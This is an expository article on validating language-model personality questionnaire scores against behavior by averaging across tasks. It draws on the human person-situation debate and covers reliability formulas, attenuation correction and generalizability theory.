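# Aggregating behavior across many tasks when validating language-model personality scores

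## Questionnaire scores, single tasks and the case for averaging

In a personality questionnaire, people rate how well a list of statements describes them, and psychologists turn the answers into scores on traits such as agreeableness. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models. If a model scores high on agreeableness, users and developers want to know whether it will also act agreeably, for example by giving ground in a negotiation, staying polite to a rude customer, or splitting a sum of money fairly in an economic game.

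Researchers compare a language model's questionnaire score with its behavior, often on one task at a time, and usually find only a weak relationship. Psychologists who study people found similarly weak relationships in the 1920s and, after more than half a century of debate, mostly concluded that these did not make trait scores meaningless. A single act is too noisy, and depends too much on its setting, for any trait score to predict it well, so the score should be compared with an average over many acts. Whether this defense also works for language models is an open question, but the debate about people shows what conditions it requires.

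### How a model gets a score

Psychologists define a trait as a lasting tendency that differs between individuals and should show in many situations. Mottus (2020) defines it more loosely, as any fairly stable psychological or behavioral difference between people, however broad or narrow. Under both definitions, "agreeable" means more agreeable than others, so a study needs many respondents. In human research a respondent is a person, while in language-model research it is whatever the researcher treats as one individual, whether that is a model, a model with a persona, or a model under one sampling setting.

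The best-known set of traits is the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A Big Five questionnaire has several statements, or items, for each trait. An agreeableness item might read "I am considerate of other people's feelings", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Another might read "I start quarrels", where agreement counts against the trait, so the researcher reverses the answer before averaging, turning a 5 into a 1. Whether agreement counts for or against the trait is called the item's keying. The self-report score for a trait is the average over all its items.

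To give such a questionnaire to a language model, a researcher writes a prompt that contains one item or the whole list, along with an instruction to answer with a number. The model produces text by drawing each next piece at random from a set of likely continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the most likely one. Near zero, the same prompt gets almost the same answer every time. At higher settings the answers vary, so researchers run each item repeatedly and average the results. They can also put a persona prompt before the items, such as "You are a blunt and competitive trader", and the model then answers in that role. Researchers who need a large sample can use different personas to get dozens of respondents from one model.

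Validation compares questionnaire scores with scores on behavioral tasks. A behavioral task is a prompt or exercise in which the model acts or makes a choice, and someone scores what it does. A battery is a set of tasks that target the same trait, and a composite is a respondent's average score across the battery.

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores are related across respondents. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1, respondents' scores on one measure exactly predict their scores on the other, and higher scores on one go with higher scores on the other. At 0, there is no linear relation. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one score that is associated with variation in the other, so a correlation of .20 accounts for 4 percent. Two correlations matter throughout this subject. The trait-behavior correlation is between self-report scores and behavior scores,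 and the inter-task correlation is the average correlation between two tasks in the same battery.

Reliability is the share of the differences in a score that would recur if the researcher measured again with comparable tasks, runs or raters. Validity is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid. Suppose some models nearly always pick 4 and others nearly always pick 3, whatever the item. On a questionnaire without reversed items, their agreeableness scores will differ consistently, but the difference will have nothing to do with agreeableness. The case for averaging starts from the fact that a score cannot be valid unless it is reliable. If most of the differences in a score are noise, it cannot correlate strongly with anything.

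### Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren

In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 schoolchildren a set of 33 behavioral tests of honesty, altruism and self-control. Krahe's *Personality and Social Psychology* describes the part on deceit, in which the children had chances to cheat, lie and steal. They could steal money, for example, at a party, during play and in the classroom. The children had no reason to think that anyone would find out, and the researchers secretly recorded what they did. If honesty is a trait, the children who cheat should generally be the ones who steal. The correlations between the measures of deceit ranged from −.003 to .312. Across the tests, the average correlation between two tests was about .20.

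Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is specific to situations. They saw little support for an inner disposition that makes a child honest or dishonest everywhere, and they advised psychologists who want to predict deceit to study which features of a situation encourage or suppress it.

In the same data, a composite of five of the altruism tests correlates .61 with a child's reputation for altruism. J. Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley emphasized the contrast between this figure and .20 in 1983, but the contrast somewhat overstates the benefit of averaging tests. The .20 is the correlation between one test and another, while the .61 is the correlation between five tests and a reputation, which already pools what other people have seen of a child on many occasions. The higher figure therefore reflects aggregation on both sides. It still counts against the strong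 form of Hartshorne and May's conclusion, because reputation could hardly correlate .61 with test behavior if the tests picked up only the situation of the moment.

Gordon Allport, an early theorist of traits, had objected on other grounds in 1937. His first complaint, in Krahe's account, was that the investigators had decided for themselves which acts belonged together. A child with plenty of pocket money might lie to escape punishment but have no reason to steal from a classmate, so for that child lying and stealing are not signs of one tendency. Allport's second complaint was that a correlation over thousands of children describes the sample and cannot show whether any particular child behaves consistently. Averaging resolves neither complaint, and both apply to anyone who assembles a battery of tasks on a hunch that they measure the same thing.

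### Mischel's coefficient

The dispute spread to the whole field in 1968, when Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*. Mischel reviewed studies that related questionnaire scores to an outside measure and repeatedly found correlations between .20 and .30. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, quotes the passage in which Mischel proposed the name "personality coefficient" for correlations of this size. The passage applies the name only when the outside measure is not another questionnaire, because Mischel knew that questionnaires correlate much more strongly with each other than with what people do.

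According to Funder, a correlation of .30 is not as weak as it sounds. Later writers raised the supposed ceiling to .40, and correlations in this range let a researcher get 65 to 70 percent of two-way predictions right, compared with 50 percent by chance. They are also about as large as the effects in some famous experiments on the power of the situation, when both are put on the same scale. Funder adds that personality scores predict long-term life outcomes as well as specific acts in the laboratory. A trait-behavior correlation of .25 on one task is therefore a poor reason to declare a trait unreal, even without averaging across tasks.

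Those experiments make it easy to confuse two kinds of consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes one in which participants heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 percent tried to help, compared with 7 percent of those who sat beside a stranger who did nothing. The situation had an enormous effect on the average person, but the result doesn't show whether the people who are readiest to help when alone are also the readiest in company. Krahe uses "absolute consistency" to mean that a person's conduct stays the same in every setting, and "relative consistency" to mean that people keep their rank order while everyone's conduct shifts. Trait psychologists claim only relative consistency, and a correlation measures only that. A task that makes every respondent behave better or worse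 therefore doesn't change the correlation unless it also removes the differences between them. This can happen in "strong" situations, where rules and norms leave little choice and where, Krahe reports, traits predict behavior less well.

### Averaging as the reply

Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel that researchers had been comparing a good measure with a bad one. A questionnaire pools many items because nobody would trust a personality test with a single question. Yet researchers often correlated questionnaire scores with a single act on a single day, which is in effect a one-item test of behavior.

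Suppose one student is slightly more sociable than another. On a given day, a headache or a deadline changes how much either of them talks by far more than that difference, so the less sociable student will often talk more. Over a month, these effects roughly even out, and the difference in sociability remains. Under the principle of aggregation, named by Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley, a sum of several measurements is a steadier and less biased estimate than any one of them, because the errors in the separate measurements tend to cancel. How fast they cancel depends on the number of measurements and how strongly the measurements correlate, by a formula that testing psychologists had already used for decades.

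Epstein tested the idea in four studies, published in 1979 and summarized by Krahe. In the first, people reported their emotions every day for a month. For six pleasant emotions, one day's reports correlated .36 on average with the next day's. When Epstein correlated the average of all odd days with the average of all even days, the figure was .88. In the second study, acquaintances recorded participants' impulsive and sociable behavior for 14 days. The third used objective measures, ranging from heart rate to borrowing a pencil from the tutor. In both, correlations rose in the same way as the number of days grew. The fourth study is the closest to the problem with language models, because Epstein compared 14-day averages of behavior with standard personality questionnaires and found substantial correlations.

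In the first study, the correlations between two days before averaging ranged from −.04 for self-punishment to .81 for discharging tension. A researcher who compared two days on just one of these measures could have seemed to prove almost anything about consistency. When Epstein computed reliability for each person separately, the steadiest participant reached .95 on the pleasant emotions and the least steady only .13, though both had the same number of days. Averaging reveals a stable level only where there is one, and some people did not seem to have one.

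In another paper, Epstein warned that inappropriate aggregation loses information and can even lower reliability and validity. He argued that appropriate aggregation reduces the error that comes from unrepresentative situations, occasions, judges, acts or subjects. Even without such error, a broad sample of acts would be the right comparison for a trait, because a trait is a broad disposition. Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen had made a similar argument about attitudes.

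In at least one study, variety seems to matter more than repetition. Krahe reports that Robert Gifford found that a collection of different friendly acts correlated better with a questionnaire on affiliativeness than many observations of one such act did. Debbie Moskowitz watched children for eight weeks and recorded five kinds of dominant behavior and five kinds of dependent behavior. For dominance, the sum of four kinds predicted the fifth better than any of the four did alone. This was not true of dependency, and the five kinds of dependent behavior correlated poorly with one another even after eight weeks of averaging. Dependency may not have been a single trait in those children.

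### Stability over time and consistency across situations

Mischel had a strong reply. Epstein's most striking figures compare odd days with even days in the same people's ordinary lives, so they show that a person's average level is stable over time, which nobody had seriously denied. The dispute was about consistency across situations. The philosopher John Doris, whose definitions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, calls a trait stable if it shows repeatedly in similar conditions and consistent if it shows across widely different ones. For example, a person who always eats moderately in restaurants has a stable trait of temperance, but the trait is consistent only if the person is also moderate at home, in airports and with drink.

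In 1982 Mischel and Philip Peake applied the distinction to observations of college students' conscientious and friendly behavior. They could average over repeated occasions of the same behavior or over different behaviors that should express the same trait. Averaging over occasions raised stability a good deal. Consistency across different kinds of behavior stayed low, and averaging did not raise it nearly as much. They proposed that psychologists give up the search for cross-situational consistency and understand personality through its stability over time.

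Their result arises because repeating a task does not reduce task-specific variance, the stable differences that appear on that task and not on others. Suppose a student comes to lectures on time for reasons specific to lectures, such as liking the lecturer or living nearby. Thirty observations of the student's arrival will measure lecture punctuality very well, but they will not make it correlate with tidy notes. Only averaging over different tasks reduces the share of task-specific variance, and only if the tasks have something else in common.

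James Conley, and separately Sampo Paunonen and Douglas Jackson, reanalyzed Mischel and Peake's data with other procedures and found substantially more consistency than they had. Thomas Monson and colleagues criticized averaging. They argued that a large collection of acts predicts well mainly because it is more likely to contain one predictable act, and they showed that once a collection contains such an act, adding more acts does not raise the correlation with the trait. If they are right, a researcher gains more from finding which situations let a trait show than from adding tasks.

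The most useful data on this question come from Diener and Larsen (1984), *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, because the paper gives both averaged and unaveraged figures for the same people. For six weeks, 42 students at the University of Illinois wore watches whose alarms went off at two random moments a day. At each alarm, the students recorded how they felt and what they were doing, giving 3,512 occasions in all, about 84 per student. These records let Diener and Larsen check whether students who were more cheerful than others at work were also more cheerful than others at play, and whether the first three weeks agreed with the second three. They then worked back from the averages to estimate the figures for two single, randomly chosen moments. The figures here include a correction for measurement error.

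| Response | Work against recreation, averaged | Work against recreation, single moments | First against second three weeks, averaged | Across the two periods, single moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings | .77 | .11 | .95 | .48 |
| Negative feelings | .81 | .13 | .93 | .39 |
| Physical activity | .54 | .04 | .66 | .08 |
| Productivity | .19 | .01 | .71 | .10 |
| Sociability | .01 | .00 | .35 | .03 |
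| Satisfaction with life | .98 | .67 | .99 | .87 |

For positive feelings, the expected correlation between one moment at work and one moment of recreation is .11, so a researcher who compared only single moments might well report that people have no consistent level of happiness. Averages over about 28 moments of each kind correlate .77, which strongly supports Epstein's case for averaging. But productivity fits what Mischel and Peake would expect, since it is stable over time (.71) and barely consistent between work and recreation (.19). Sociability, which on this form meant the wish for company, shows no consistency between work and recreation even after six weeks of averaging.

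The choice of situations mattered too. Physical activity correlated .76 between novel and typical situations, but .15 between being with others and being alone. A researcher who had picked only one of these pairs would have drawn a confident but wrong conclusion about consistency in general. Across 32 ratings, though, responses that were more stable over time also tended to be more consistent across situations (a correlation of .81), which is hard to reconcile with Mischel and Peake's sharp distinction between stability and consistency.

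With 42 students, the lower correlations are imprecise. The single-moment figures are calculated, since nobody correlated actual pairs of moments. "Physical activity" and "productivity" are the students' own ratings, so the study did not observe behavior directly. A student who tends to choose high numbers would look consistent everywhere. When Diener and Larsen controlled for that habit and for the wish to look good, the three-week correlations for positive and negative feelings fell only from about .80 to about .77.

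Diener and Larsen cautioned that a correlation can be large merely because more occasions went into it, so studies that averaged over different numbers of occasions are hard to compare. They also insisted that the high averaged figures do not make personality any better at explaining a single response, because the correlations for single moments remain low. William Fleeson later used this distinction to reconcile the two sides in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, arguing that Mischel's side was right about momentary behavior and the trait psychologists were right about how people typically act over long stretches.

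Mischel (2004) did not fully accept the case for averaging. He had come to look for consistency in the stable pattern of a person's variation across situations, as when someone is reliably warm at work and curt at home. Averaging over work and home erases that pattern. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, since Funder cites research in which people's general levels of behavior had a stability of about .80 and their individual patterns of variation only about .30. Still, a researcher who reports only a composite will not notice what was lost.

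### What carries over to language models

The statistics of averaging apply to any set of scores. Where averaging succeeded with people, it did so because, beneath the noise, people had lasting differences that showed up in more than one kind of situation. That language models have such differences is only a hypothesis. If a self-report score measures a trait in models, then different tasks for that trait should correlate positively with one another, if only weakly, and the correlation between the self-report score and average behavior should rise as the average includes more tasks.

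Mischel and Peake's objection applies more strongly to language models than it did to students, because repeating a prompt is so easy. A researcher can run one prompt a thousand times in an afternoon and get a very reliable average, but this is like watching a student arrive at the same lecture a thousand times. The repeated runs are like added occasions. Testing whether a trait is broad requires different tasks, which correspond to different situations.

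Questionnaire scores may also predict behavior less well in language models than in people. Someone who agrees with "I am considerate of other people's feelings" can draw on years of memories of their own conduct, even if those memories are flattering. A language model normally has no record of its earlier conversations, so its answer may reflect how people tend to answer such items, or how its developers trained it to describe itself, more than how it behaves. In that case, its behavior could be consistent across tasks but only weakly related to its questionnaire scores. Averaging across tasks would then measure its behavior reliably, but the trait-behavior correlation would stay near zero.

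If instead the tasks do not correlate with each other, as with dependent behavior among the children in Moskowitz's study, adding more tasks will not help, and the more likely problem is the assumption that the tasks reflect one trait. A researcher therefore needs the correlations between tasks, as well as the trait-behavior correlation, to tell whether the problem lies in the questionnaire or the set of tasks.

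## How averaging tasks changes a correlation

A researcher can calculate how strongly a self-report score will correlate with a composite of any number of tasks from the score's average correlation with a single task and the average correlation between tasks. The correlation rises quickly with the first few tasks, then more slowly, and levels off at a ceiling that is usually well below 1.

### The composite formula

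Suppose each respondent has a self-report score and a score on each of *k* tasks. The researcher first standardizes the scores on each task by subtracting their average over respondents and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Every task then has a standard deviation of 1, so a task scored from 0 to 100 doesn't outweigh one scored from 1 to 5 in the average. The researcher standardizes the self-report scores the same way.

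If five tasks each correlate .20 with the self-report score and .20 with one another, their sum correlates .33 with the self-report score. For standardized scores, a correlation equals a covariance, which measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. Covariances add, so the sum has a covariance of 5 × .20 = 1 with the self-report score. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the sum gives the correlation. The variance of the sum, which is its standard deviation squared, includes a variance of 1 from each task and a covariance of .20 between each task and each of the four others, which makes 20 covariances. The variance is therefore 5 + 20 × .20 = 9, the standard deviation is 3, and the correlation is 1/3, or .33.

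The same steps with letters in place of numbers give the composite formula:

r_k = r_xy √k / √(1 + (k − 1) r_yy)

Here r_xy is the average trait-behavior correlation for a single task, r_yy is the inter-task correlation, and r_k is the correlation between the self-report score and the composite of *k* tasks. Averaging the tasks gives the same r_k as adding them, because dividing every respondent's total by *k* doesn't change correlations. The *composite_r_scalar* function in the R package psychmeta computes r_k from r_xy, r_yy and *k*.

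The formula is exact for tasks that the same respondents have already done, whatever the tasks measure. Its result is a forecast when it covers tasks that nobody has run yet, because those tasks may correlate less well with the questionnaire or with each other.

### The ceiling

With r_xy fixed at .20, the composite correlation depends on the inter-task correlation as follows.

| Inter-task correlation | 1 task | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | Limit |
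|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | .20 | .41 | .53 | .64 | .89 |
| .20 | .20 | .33 | .38 | .41 | .45 |
| .50 | .20 | .26 | .27 | .28 | .28 |

When tasks correlate .20 with each other, going from one task to five raises the composite correlation by .13, and adding fifteen more raises it by only .08. As *k* grows, the composite correlation approaches an upper limit of r_xy / √r_yy, which here is .20 / √.20 = .45.

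Averaging tasks raises r_xy less when the tasks correlate strongly with each other, because each new task mostly repeats what the others already measured. If two tasks correlated perfectly, averaging them would change nothing. Ability tests for language models correlate more strongly with each other than behavioral tasks usually do. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between two subtasks across models is .64. At that level, averaging can multiply r_xy by at most 1.25, compared with 2.24 when the inter-task correlation is .20.

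The figures for an inter-task correlation of .05 are not a reason to prefer tasks that barely agree, because they describe an unlikely case in which the questionnaire correlates .89 with whatever the tasks have in common. Noisier tasks usually lower both the correlation between tasks and each task's correlation with the questionnaire. If the questionnaire correlates .45 with what the tasks share, tasks that correlate .05 with each other will each correlate only about .10 with the questionnaire, and the ceiling stays at .45. Getting as close to that ceiling as 20 tasks do with an inter-task correlation of .20 then takes 95 tasks.

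### How reliable the composite is

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula in 1910 for the reliability of a composite:

reliability = k r_yy / (1 + (k − 1) r_yy)

The result is the composite's reliability, which is the correlation to expect between it and another composite of *k* comparable tasks. With an inter-task correlation of .20, the reliability is .56 for five tasks, .71 for ten and .83 for twenty. The composite correlation equals the ceiling multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so with five tasks it is about 75 percent of the .45 ceiling.

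The Personality Project's textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* reports that five neuroticism items from human questionnaires correlate .46 with each other on average, which gives a five-item scale a reliability of .81. A researcher would need 17 behavioral tasks that correlate .20 with each other to reach the same reliability. This quantifies Epstein's complaint that single acts are too unreliable to represent a trait.

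Researchers can also solve the formula for the number of measurements. *PainterBench* (2026), a drawing benchmark for language models, does this to find how many raters it needs for a reliability of at least .75. In an earlier collection of human ratings, two people's creativity ratings of the same drawing correlated .39, so the average of eight ratings has a reliability of .84. For behavioral tasks, a reliability of .75 requires 12 tasks if they correlate .20 with each other and 57 if they correlate .05.

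A score can be reliable even when its tasks correlate very weakly, provided there are enough tasks. *FlavourBench* (2026), a culinary benchmark for language models, has a reliability of .936 with 534 tasks and would need 329 to reach .90. By the Spearman-Brown formula, both figures correspond to an average correlation of only about .03 between two tasks. A reliable overall ranking can still leave the top position uncertain. Random subsets of about half the tasks typically ranked the models almost as the full set did (a correlation of .95), but the top model stayed first in only 46 percent of the subsets.

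The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that the added tasks or raters are interchangeable with the existing ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies it to five LLM judges from different companies and treats the result as an upper bound, because disagreements between model families do not shrink as the formula assumes. Shared errors raise the reliability without making the score more valid.

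An average inter-task correlation can also hide clusters of related tasks. The Personality Project chapter gives the example of a twelve-item test whose items correlate .50 to .70 within each of three groups but only .20 across groups. The test has a reliability of .90, but a factor common to all twelve items accounts for only 54 percent of the variance in the total score. A battery with six negotiation tasks, four customer-service tasks and two economic games could have the same structure. If it did, its composite would be reliable, but much of that reliability would come from how models negotiate.

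Researchers can use this reasoning without assuming that models have traits. As the chapter shows, the Spearman-Brown figure is also the squared correlation between the composite and the average over an unlimited supply of similar tasks. On that reading, the composite only estimates how a respondent does on tasks of this kind, and whether to call that "agreeableness" is a separate question.

### Correcting for noise without adding tasks

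In 1904 Spearman pointed out that errors of measurement weaken, or attenuate, an observed correlation. He proposed a correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Correcting a correlation only for the unreliability of behavior estimates the ceiling from the composite formula, which is the correlation an unlimited number of tasks would give. For a single task with a reliability of .20 and a trait-behavior correlation of .20, the corrected correlation is .20 / √.20 = .45. Averaging five such tasks raises the correlation to .333 and the reliability to .556, but the corrected correlation is still .333 / √.556 = .45.

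The questionnaire also has measurement error. If its reliability is .80, correcting for error in both the questionnaire and the task scores raises the estimated correlation from .45 to .50. Adding tasks cannot recover the remaining .05, because that error is in the questionnaire scores.

Psychologists disagree about how widely to use the correction. The Personality Project chapter cites Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who would correct every measure, and Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh, who prefer to estimate error within a statistical model of all the variables. When reliability is low, the correction can give impossible values. For example, an observed correlation of .20 and an inter-task correlation of .02 give a corrected correlation of 1.41, above the maximum of 1. Such a result means that at least one input is wrong or that the researcher could not find many more tasks like these.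 A corrected correlation is also hypothetical, unlike one observed with a composite of twenty real tasks.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, apply a close relative of the correction to language models. They asked models to predict how often they would behave in a certain way under different conditions, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pushback in each of several school and university subjects. They then correlated predicted and measured rates across the conditions, separately for each model. For each correlation, they estimated a noise ceiling, the highest value a perfect predictor could reach given the random error in the measured rates. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated .24 with behavior on average. After dividing each correlation by its noise ceiling, the median was still only .27, so noise in the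 measured rates explains little of the weakness. The ceiling covers only the error in measuring behavior under the chosen conditions and doesn't account for how the results might differ with another set of tasks.

### The altruism tests, worked backwards

Hartshorne and May's altruism tests correlated .20 with each other, and five of them combined correlated .61 with a child's reputation. The composite formula implies that a single test correlated about .37 with reputation, on average. If the single tests had correlated only .20 with reputation, and still .20 with each other, the five combined would have correlated only .33 with it.

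Solving the formula for r_xy gives .61 × √1.8 / √5 = .37. The individual tests must therefore have correlated about .37 with reputation on average, and averaging them raised the correlation to .61. The .20 is the average correlation between tests across the whole set, and these five may have correlated more or less strongly with each other. If they correlated .10 with each other, the estimate for a single test falls to .32, and if they correlated .30, it rises to .40. All three estimates are well above .20.

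A test of altruism can correlate better with a child's reputation for altruism than with another test, because reputation pools many acts. Suppose each test correlates .45 with a child's general altruism, and reputation correlates .82 with it. Two tests will then correlate .45 × .45 = .20 with each other, and each will correlate .45 × .82 = .37 with reputation.

A researcher therefore cannot infer a trait-behavior correlation of .20 from an inter-task correlation of .20, or the reverse. A set of language-model tasks might correlate .20 with each other while each correlates only .05 with the questionnaire. Averaging twenty such tasks would raise the correlation with the questionnaire to .10, and the limit with more tasks would be .11, so the human figure of .61 is no reason to expect a higher correlation from them.

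### When more tasks do not help

Averaging across tasks multiplies the existing trait-behavior correlation, so if the average correlation r_xy is zero, the composite correlation is zero for any number of tasks. This average must keep the sign of each task's correlation, so tasks can cancel each other. For example, if two tasks correlate .30 with the self-report score and two correlate −.30, their composite correlates zero with it.

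Correlations may cancel only because the researcher scored some tasks backwards, which can be fixed by reversing those scores. The questionnaire may also really predict the opposite behavior on some tasks. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gives an example of this second case. Its questionnaire follows the theory of planned behavior, in which stated intentions predict deliberate acts. One of its tasks tests implicit bias, which intentions need not predict under that theory. Models that stated stronger intentions to avoid bias gave more stereotyped responses on that test. The average correlation between self-report and behavior is .25 with the bias test and .40 without it. Leaving the test out is defensible because the theory gives a reason that does not depend on the result. Dropping tasks just because their correlations are negative could produce a positive average from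 noise.

If a critic reports a trait-behavior correlation of .20 on one task, the reply "use more tasks" can therefore be tested. A defender can run five tasks, estimate r_xy and r_yy, write down the forecast for twenty, and then run the other fifteen. If the forecast is .41 and the composite correlates .15, either the new tasks did not behave like the old ones or the first estimates were too high by chance. The test needs many respondents as well as many tasks. With 30 models, a true correlation of .33 can easily come out anywhere between 0 and .6, and adding tasks does not narrow that range.

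Noisy measurement of behavior does not always explain a weak correlation with personality scores. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used recorded runs of 80 models on 12 kinds of agent task to measure hundreds of features of how the models acted and wrote. They kept a feature only if, among other things, its average correlation between kinds of task was at least .30, and they combined the remaining features into six broader factors. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a feature that just meets this threshold has a reliability of .84 for a model with runs on all 12 kinds of task, and .46 for a model with runs on two, the minimum number. The factors had almost no relation to the models' Big Five scores. Among the pairs of factors and traits that should match, the highest correlation in the expected direction was .12, between stating plans and conscientiousness.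 Even with a reliability of .46, correcting for attenuation would raise this only to .18. Noise in the behavioral measure is therefore not a convincing explanation for the weak correlation, though stating a plan at each step may be a poor stand-in for conscientiousness.

### Predicting a single act

When averaging across twenty tasks raises the correlation between a self-report score and behavior to .41, the score still correlates .20, on average, with behavior on each task. The researcher is now predicting average behavior, and behavior on any single task is as hard to predict as before. The score accounts for 17 percent of the variation in average behavior and 4 percent of the variation on one task. *The Person-Situation Debate*, published by W. W. Norton, explains how to convert a correlation into the percentage of two-way predictions that are correct, which is about 70 percent for .41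 and 60 percent for .20.

A better questionnaire could improve on that, but only up to a limit. Even a model's exact average behavior over every task of a certain kind would correlate only √r_yy with any one of the tasks, or .45 if the inter-task correlation is .20. About 80 percent of the variation on that task would remain unexplained, because it comes from the particular task and from chance.

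For many purposes this hardly matters. The W. W. Norton chapter points out that people choosing a roommate or an employee want to know how the person will act in general, more than what they will do at a given moment. A company that uses a model for thousands of customer conversations a day cares mainly about its average politeness, and one curt reply does little harm.

An average is the wrong measure when a single act can do serious damage. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 requests. In a battery of 20 tasks with 100 runs each, there is an 82 percent chance that this never happens, and a single occurrence would barely change the composite. A million requests in deployment would produce about 100 cases. An average also cannot distinguish a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each request from one that always fails on one particular request in 10,000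 and never on the others. Anyone who finds that request can make the second model fail at will.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's probability of producing a harmful behavior. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar test on 7,725 paraphrases of 309 queries. Estimates from 30 percent of them closely approximated the chance that the worst query among the remaining 70 percent would exceed a given level of risk. Both methods measure harmful behavior directly for each query and require no trait score.

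## What is averaged: runs, wordings, tasks and judges

Running one prompt a thousand times removes the sampling noise from a model's behavior score but doesn't reduce the task-specific variance. It also doesn't reduce the errors that come from how the researcher worded the task or, for open-ended responses, from which LLM judge scored them.

### Splitting the variance

In 1972 Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published a book on generalizability theory, which extends reliability to scores with several sources of error. In the simplest design, every model does every task in every wording, and every judge scores every response. A statistical analysis then splits the score variance into components.

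| Component | Example | Averaging divides it by |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One model gives ground more than the others throughout | Nothing |
| Model-by-task | It gives ground over salaries but not over refunds | Number of tasks |
| Model-by-wording | It gives ground in a "discussion" but not in a "negotiation" | Number of wordings |
| Model-by-judge | One judge reads its short replies as hostile and the others don't | Number of judges |
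| Residual | It gives ground on one run and not on the next | Number of responses |

A trait score should capture the first component. For a researcher who wants to rank models by their general tendency, the other four are errors, and the reliability of the average is:

reliability = M / (M + MT/n_t + MW/n_w + MJ/n_j + R/n)

M is the model variance; MT, MW and MJ are the model's interactions with task, wording and judge; and R is the residual, which here is mostly run noise. The formula divides MT, MW, MJ and R by the numbers of tasks, wordings, judges and responses, respectively. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) applies the same rule to ratings of patients, dividing each interaction with the patient by the number of rating models, prompt templates or answer formats averaged. If tasks and runs are the only sources of error and each task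 has one run, the formula reduces to Spearman-Brown.

The divisor for wording error depends on the design. If each task has its own wordings, adding tasks also adds wordings, and the error shrinks as their total number grows. A system prompt or answer format shared by the whole battery counts as one wording, however many tasks there are.

The formula omits differences that affect all models equally. *Measure what Matters* (2025) gave situational judgment tests, which describe a situation and ask for a response, to language models with different personas. The scenario accounted for 39 percent of the variance in responses and the persona for 3.7 percent. The 39 percent only means that some scenarios draw higher scores from every persona, which doesn't change how the personas rank. Scenario differences do count as error when the question is whether a model gives ground more than half the time,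 rather than more often than other models. Generalizability theory calls this absolute error.

The main threat to the ranking is the remaining 57 percent, which mixes persona-by-scenario patterns with noise because the analysis did not separate them. If all of it is error, a ranking based on one scenario has a reliability of only .06, and reaching .80 would take about 60 scenarios. Other behaviors may need fewer scenarios. In *RealityTest* (2026), which measured how often models disclose that they are an AI, the model accounted for 18 percent of the variance in text and 10 percent in speech, about as much as the theme of the scenario.

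### One hundred samples

Suppose the model variance is .20, the model-by-task variance is .50 and the run noise is .30, with no error from wordings or judges. Scores on two tasks with one run each then correlate .20. A researcher who can collect 100 samples per model could allocate them in several ways. The values in the last column are calculated assuming that the self-report score correlates .45 with what the tasks have in common.

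| Design | Model-by-task error left | Run noise left | Reliability | Trait-behavior correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 run | .50 | .30 | .20 | .20 |
| 1 task, 100 runs | .50 | .003 | .28 | .24 |
| 4 tasks, 25 runs each | .125 | .003 | .61 | .35 |
| 10 tasks, 10 runs each | .05 | .003 | .79 | .40 |
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | .005 | .003 | .96 | .44 |

Any design with 100 samples reduces run noise to .003, so reliability differs only with the number of tasks. One task with 100 runs has a reliability of .20 / (.20 + .50 + .003) = .28, and even unlimited runs would raise it only to .29. Ten tasks with ten runs each use the same number of samples but have a reliability of .20 / (.20 + .05 + .003) = .79.

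By this arithmetic, a researcher should always run a new task, if one is available, rather than repeat an old one. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports a similar result from splitting about 350,000 scores by LLM judges into components. At every budget examined, the best design ran each judge once on each answer. But new tasks take time to write and check, while extra runs take little effort. Single runs also cannot separate model-by-task variance from run noise, so if the tasks correlate poorly, the researcher will not know whether the models really differ from task to task or the scores are just noisy. A small pilot with several runs per task can separate the two before the main study.

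Run noise can also be hidden by the way requests are handled. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges stored their replies, and at first it returned an identical copy for 99.8 percent of repeated requests. Anyone who missed this would have thought the judges were perfectly consistent. Setting the temperature to zero has a similar but milder effect. It makes repeated responses agree without making them more typical of the model's behavior on other tasks.

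### Stable on one task, different on the next

The size of the model-by-task component in real models depends on the behavior. Zhao and colleagues measured 318 features of agent behavior, and 179 were reproducible when they split each model's runs on the same kind of task into two halves. Only 118 of those also met the threshold for correlation between kinds of task. About a third of the reproducible features were therefore too weak a guide to how a model would behave on other kinds of task, and more runs would not have changed that.

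*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) compared repeated attempts at one task with attempts at different tasks. The researchers took 9,191 attempts by six agents to fix software bugs and described each by twelve features, such as the number of steps and the share of steps that edited files. They trained a program to predict success from these features and recorded how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction for each attempt. An agent's consistency is the average similarity between these records, where similarity is 1 for identical patterns and near 0 for unrelated ones.

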